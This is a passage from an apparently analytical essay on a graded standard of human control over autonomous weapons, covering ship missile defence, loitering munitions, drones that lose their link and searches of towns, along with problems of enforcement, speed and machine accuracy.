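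| A system searches a town for fighters | Passes both only if the person has time and separate information | Fails both, because even a small area contains many civilians and the commander cannot tell whom the system will attack | Fails both, because no test covers everything that people in a town might do | Passes both only if the person's choice is a real one |

In the ship's case, suppose six missiles flying at 900 metres a second appear at once, 27 kilometres away. They will arrive in 30 seconds. If the crew needs 10 seconds to approve each interception, it can approve only three in time. In a footnote to their 2019 report, Amoroso and Tamburrini concede that some defensive functions may be too fast for a person to follow, and suggest a special regime in which the display uses colours to show how certain the system is about each object.

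The more useful human decision comes earlier. According to Davidovic, a commander using the Aegis system decides in advance how much autonomy to give it against each kind of threat. The commander could allow automatic fire only at very fast, low objects heading for the ship, and only when an attack seems likely. She can be held responsible for that choice, though she can't guarantee it will work. The exception for defence against objects depends on the machine correctly identifying them as objects, and a Patriot battery once mistook a piloted Tornado jet for a missile.

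The radar case shows that the graded scheme can be stricter than the two tests require. A half-hour search of empty desert does well on both tests, but the munition loiters, which pushes it towards Level 1 or 2. States would have to agree on an exception, or accept that half an hour and a few square kilometres are limited enough. Strictness can also do harm, because an army forbidden to use the munition might shell the area instead, and shells explode with or without a radar signal.

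It is also unclear who begins the attack. Smith notes that we could describe a Harpy as a machine that starts attacks by itself, or as one that narrows an attack a person started. Both descriptions fit, so the choice between them matters less than how long the commander's knowledge of the area would stay accurate.

The drone in the third case is not an autonomous weapon as long as it attacks only the target a person chose. Davidovic describes an American anti-ship missile that can continue to its target in the last moments if it loses contact, and she does not count this as the worrying kind of autonomy. Like a gunner who has fired, the drone's operator can no longer call off the attack, so the risk to civilians depends on how much time is left before impact. Suppose civilians come near the target once every 20 minutes on average. The chance that some will arrive in time to be hurt is about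 1% if the link fails 15 seconds before impact, and about 39% if it fails ten minutes before.

The drone may also lose sight of the truck and then find two similar ones. If it picks one, it has selected a target by itself, and the operator's approval no longer covers the attack. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which asks Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement, argues that autonomy is most useful where the weaknesses of current AI are most dangerous. Jamming is a good example, because nobody can correct a jammed drone. Giving the drone a short time limit and an order to abort if it loses the target would reduce this danger, though the enemy could then defeat some attacks by jamming the drone early.

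Approval is hardest to make work in the town. Checks as brief as those reported for Lavender might formally satisfy Level 2. Amoroso and Tamburrini would object that such a choice is perfunctory, but the level by itself doesn't exclude it. The rule also needs a minimum checking time, separate intelligence and a real right to refuse.

Testing may even make a person's approval less independent. Davidovic imagines a system that recognises lawful targets better than people do. In trials, operators wrongly distrust it whenever the target is beside something that looks like a school bus. The designers remove the distracting information, and the operators make fewer mistakes because they agree with the machine more often. But if a real school bus appears, they may not see it.

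### Is a graded standard too vague to enforce?

Davidovic (2025) argues in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* that no one can act on a policy on human control without a careful list of the ways people can exercise that control. The graded scheme provides such a list, but some of its terms are still vague. States could disagree for years about whether a stretch of coast is "sufficiently structured", and an army could call almost any weapon defensive.

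By default, the stricter rule applies unless an exception clearly does, so an army gains nothing by pointing out that a term is unclear. States can also make exceptions less vague by specifying distances and times. The CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons already restricts their use by place. It forbids dropping them from the air on a military target located among a concentration of civilians.

In a monograph on American policy, Deveraux (2026) proposes defining appropriate human judgement throughout the engagement process instead of focusing on what an operator can do after activating the weapon. This would give commanders at each level clearer duties. It suits ship defence well but towns much less, because even a commander with good judgement cannot know before launch who will walk into the street an hour later.

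Checking whether armies obey the rule is harder than writing it, because a drone strike that a person approved may look identical from the ground to one in which the drone selected its own target. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest that states notify one another of proposed exceptions and give their reasons. They also mention a proposal by Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann that armies keep records of each engagement and hand them to a treaty organisation when there is enough evidence to suspect a violation.

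Few armies would willingly open their targeting records during a war. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that procedural disputes kept the November conference from even reviewing how states carry out the existing convention. For now, a graded standard would probably work mainly through armies' own lawyers, weapons reviews and courts. This enforcement would be weak, but a phrase like "appropriate levels of human judgment" would give those lawyers even less guidance.

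The default also has no effect unless states adopt it. Amoroso and Tamburrini hope that the chance to negotiate exceptions will make strict control more acceptable to military powers. This is plausible for weapons like Iron Dome. But a country that already uses loitering munitions would find it easier to block the treaty than to negotiate exceptions.

### Will speed wear it away?

Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that supervision alone won't stop armies from building weapons so fast that the supervisor only sees decisions after the machine has carried them out. They think their default would help by tying the pace of most attacks to human reaction times. It would also reduce the risk that two sides' weapons respond to each other so quickly that they start a conflict nobody intended.

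A slower army may lose, though, so each side will want to loosen the rule if it suspects the other has. The best way to limit this is to distinguish the speed an enemy imposes from the speed an army chooses. A crew under missile attack cannot slow the missiles, but a headquarters that wants to strike 1,000 buildings in a day can hire more people or strike fewer buildings. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, 1,000 checks take 250 hours, or about one eight-hour shift for 32 officers. That is expensive but feasible for an air force that can attack 1,000 buildings in a day.

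An exception for speed should therefore cover only attacks in which waiting for a person would leave somebody unprotected. Armies will try to broaden this exception. They may claim that a weapon searching for rocket launchers deep in enemy territory is protecting their own cities. This is a good reason to keep Amoroso and Tamburrini's later wording, which limits the exception to weapons that defend against incoming objects such as shells and missiles.

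### What if machines become clearly better?

*Hands on the Trigger* treats human involvement as a safeguard, but human involvement could also cause deaths. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that leaders who hold back when better options are available accept "foreseeable and avoidable harm for the sake of moral safety", and so do not stay innocent. Davidovic similarly argues that safety cannot justify keeping a person in the loop if the weapon works better without one.

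Amoroso and Tamburrini's answer is incomplete. They say that even a better machine will not be better in every situation, but the same is true of people. They also give more weight to duties than to consequences in deciding what control should involve. Their exceptions would not solve the problem either, because states could grant one only if a person still did all three jobs. The scheme would therefore forbid a machine from searching a town by itself even if it killed far fewer civilians than soldiers did.

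Having a person choose every target may lead to fewer extra wrongful attacks than it seems, because an army can use a more accurate machine to check operators' orders and block the wrongful ones. Suppose that 5% of the attacks operators order are wrongful, compared with 2% of those the machine would choose by itself. If the machine blocks 80% of the wrongful orders, 1% of all orders lead to wrongful attacks. That is lower than the machine's own rate, and a person has still chosen every target. The machine can only block this many wrongful orders if it has different information from the operators, and it will also block some lawful attacks.

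Strict control with a lock would then lead to civilian deaths mainly where cancelling or delaying a lawful attack leaves people in danger, or where the army makes up for lost attacks with cruder weapons. Cancelling or delaying an attack often leaves people in danger in missile defence, for which the scheme already allows an exception, but does so less often when an army is looking for fighters in a town.

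Showing that a machine was clearly better would also take good evidence. Suppose the true rates of wrongful attack were 3% for people with technical help and 2% for a machine. An army would need about 3,800 attacks of each kind, in similar conditions, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test, and it would have to find out who was hit in every one. If the rates were 5% and 1%, about 280 of each would be enough. Armies that investigated their attacks could therefore detect a large advantage fairly soon, and an army that does not investigate its attacks has no grounds for asking others to relax the rule.

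### The conflicts that remain

The tests can conflict even with good rules and honest armies. Suppose a rocket crew in a town is about to fire on a city across the border. An officer needs five minutes to check the target, but the crew will fire in two. If a machine attacks the crew at once, it may save people in the city but kill a family in the town whom the officer would have noticed. The commander can accept responsibility for switching the machine on, but she can't know about that family. If she waits for the officer, somebody is fully responsible for the decision, but people in the city may die because of the delay.

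Another difficulty is that an army may want a machine to search the town so that its own troops don't have to. Killing those troops would not be wrongful harm, because enemy fighters may lawfully do it, but a commander will certainly take their deaths into account. If strict control means sending soldiers into the buildings, we can't use the harm test to decide how much extra risk they should accept to protect civilians.

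The objection that a machine should never choose which people to kill also remains. People who share it will want Level 1 or 2 for any attack on human beings, even if it leads to more errors. Those who agree with Davidovic will see no reason to accept those errors.

Both tests also apply to one attack at a time, so they may miss the most important decisions. *Minotaurs Not Centaurs* (2023) suggests that in some kinds of fighting, AI may direct teams of people instead of people directing teams of robots. A system might send a squad to a certain street at a certain hour, where a soldier sees an armed man and shoots him. The soldier chose the target, knew what he was doing and could have held fire, so the attack meets Level 1. But software made the decision that led to the fight, and no rule about who selects the target would require a person to approve that decision.
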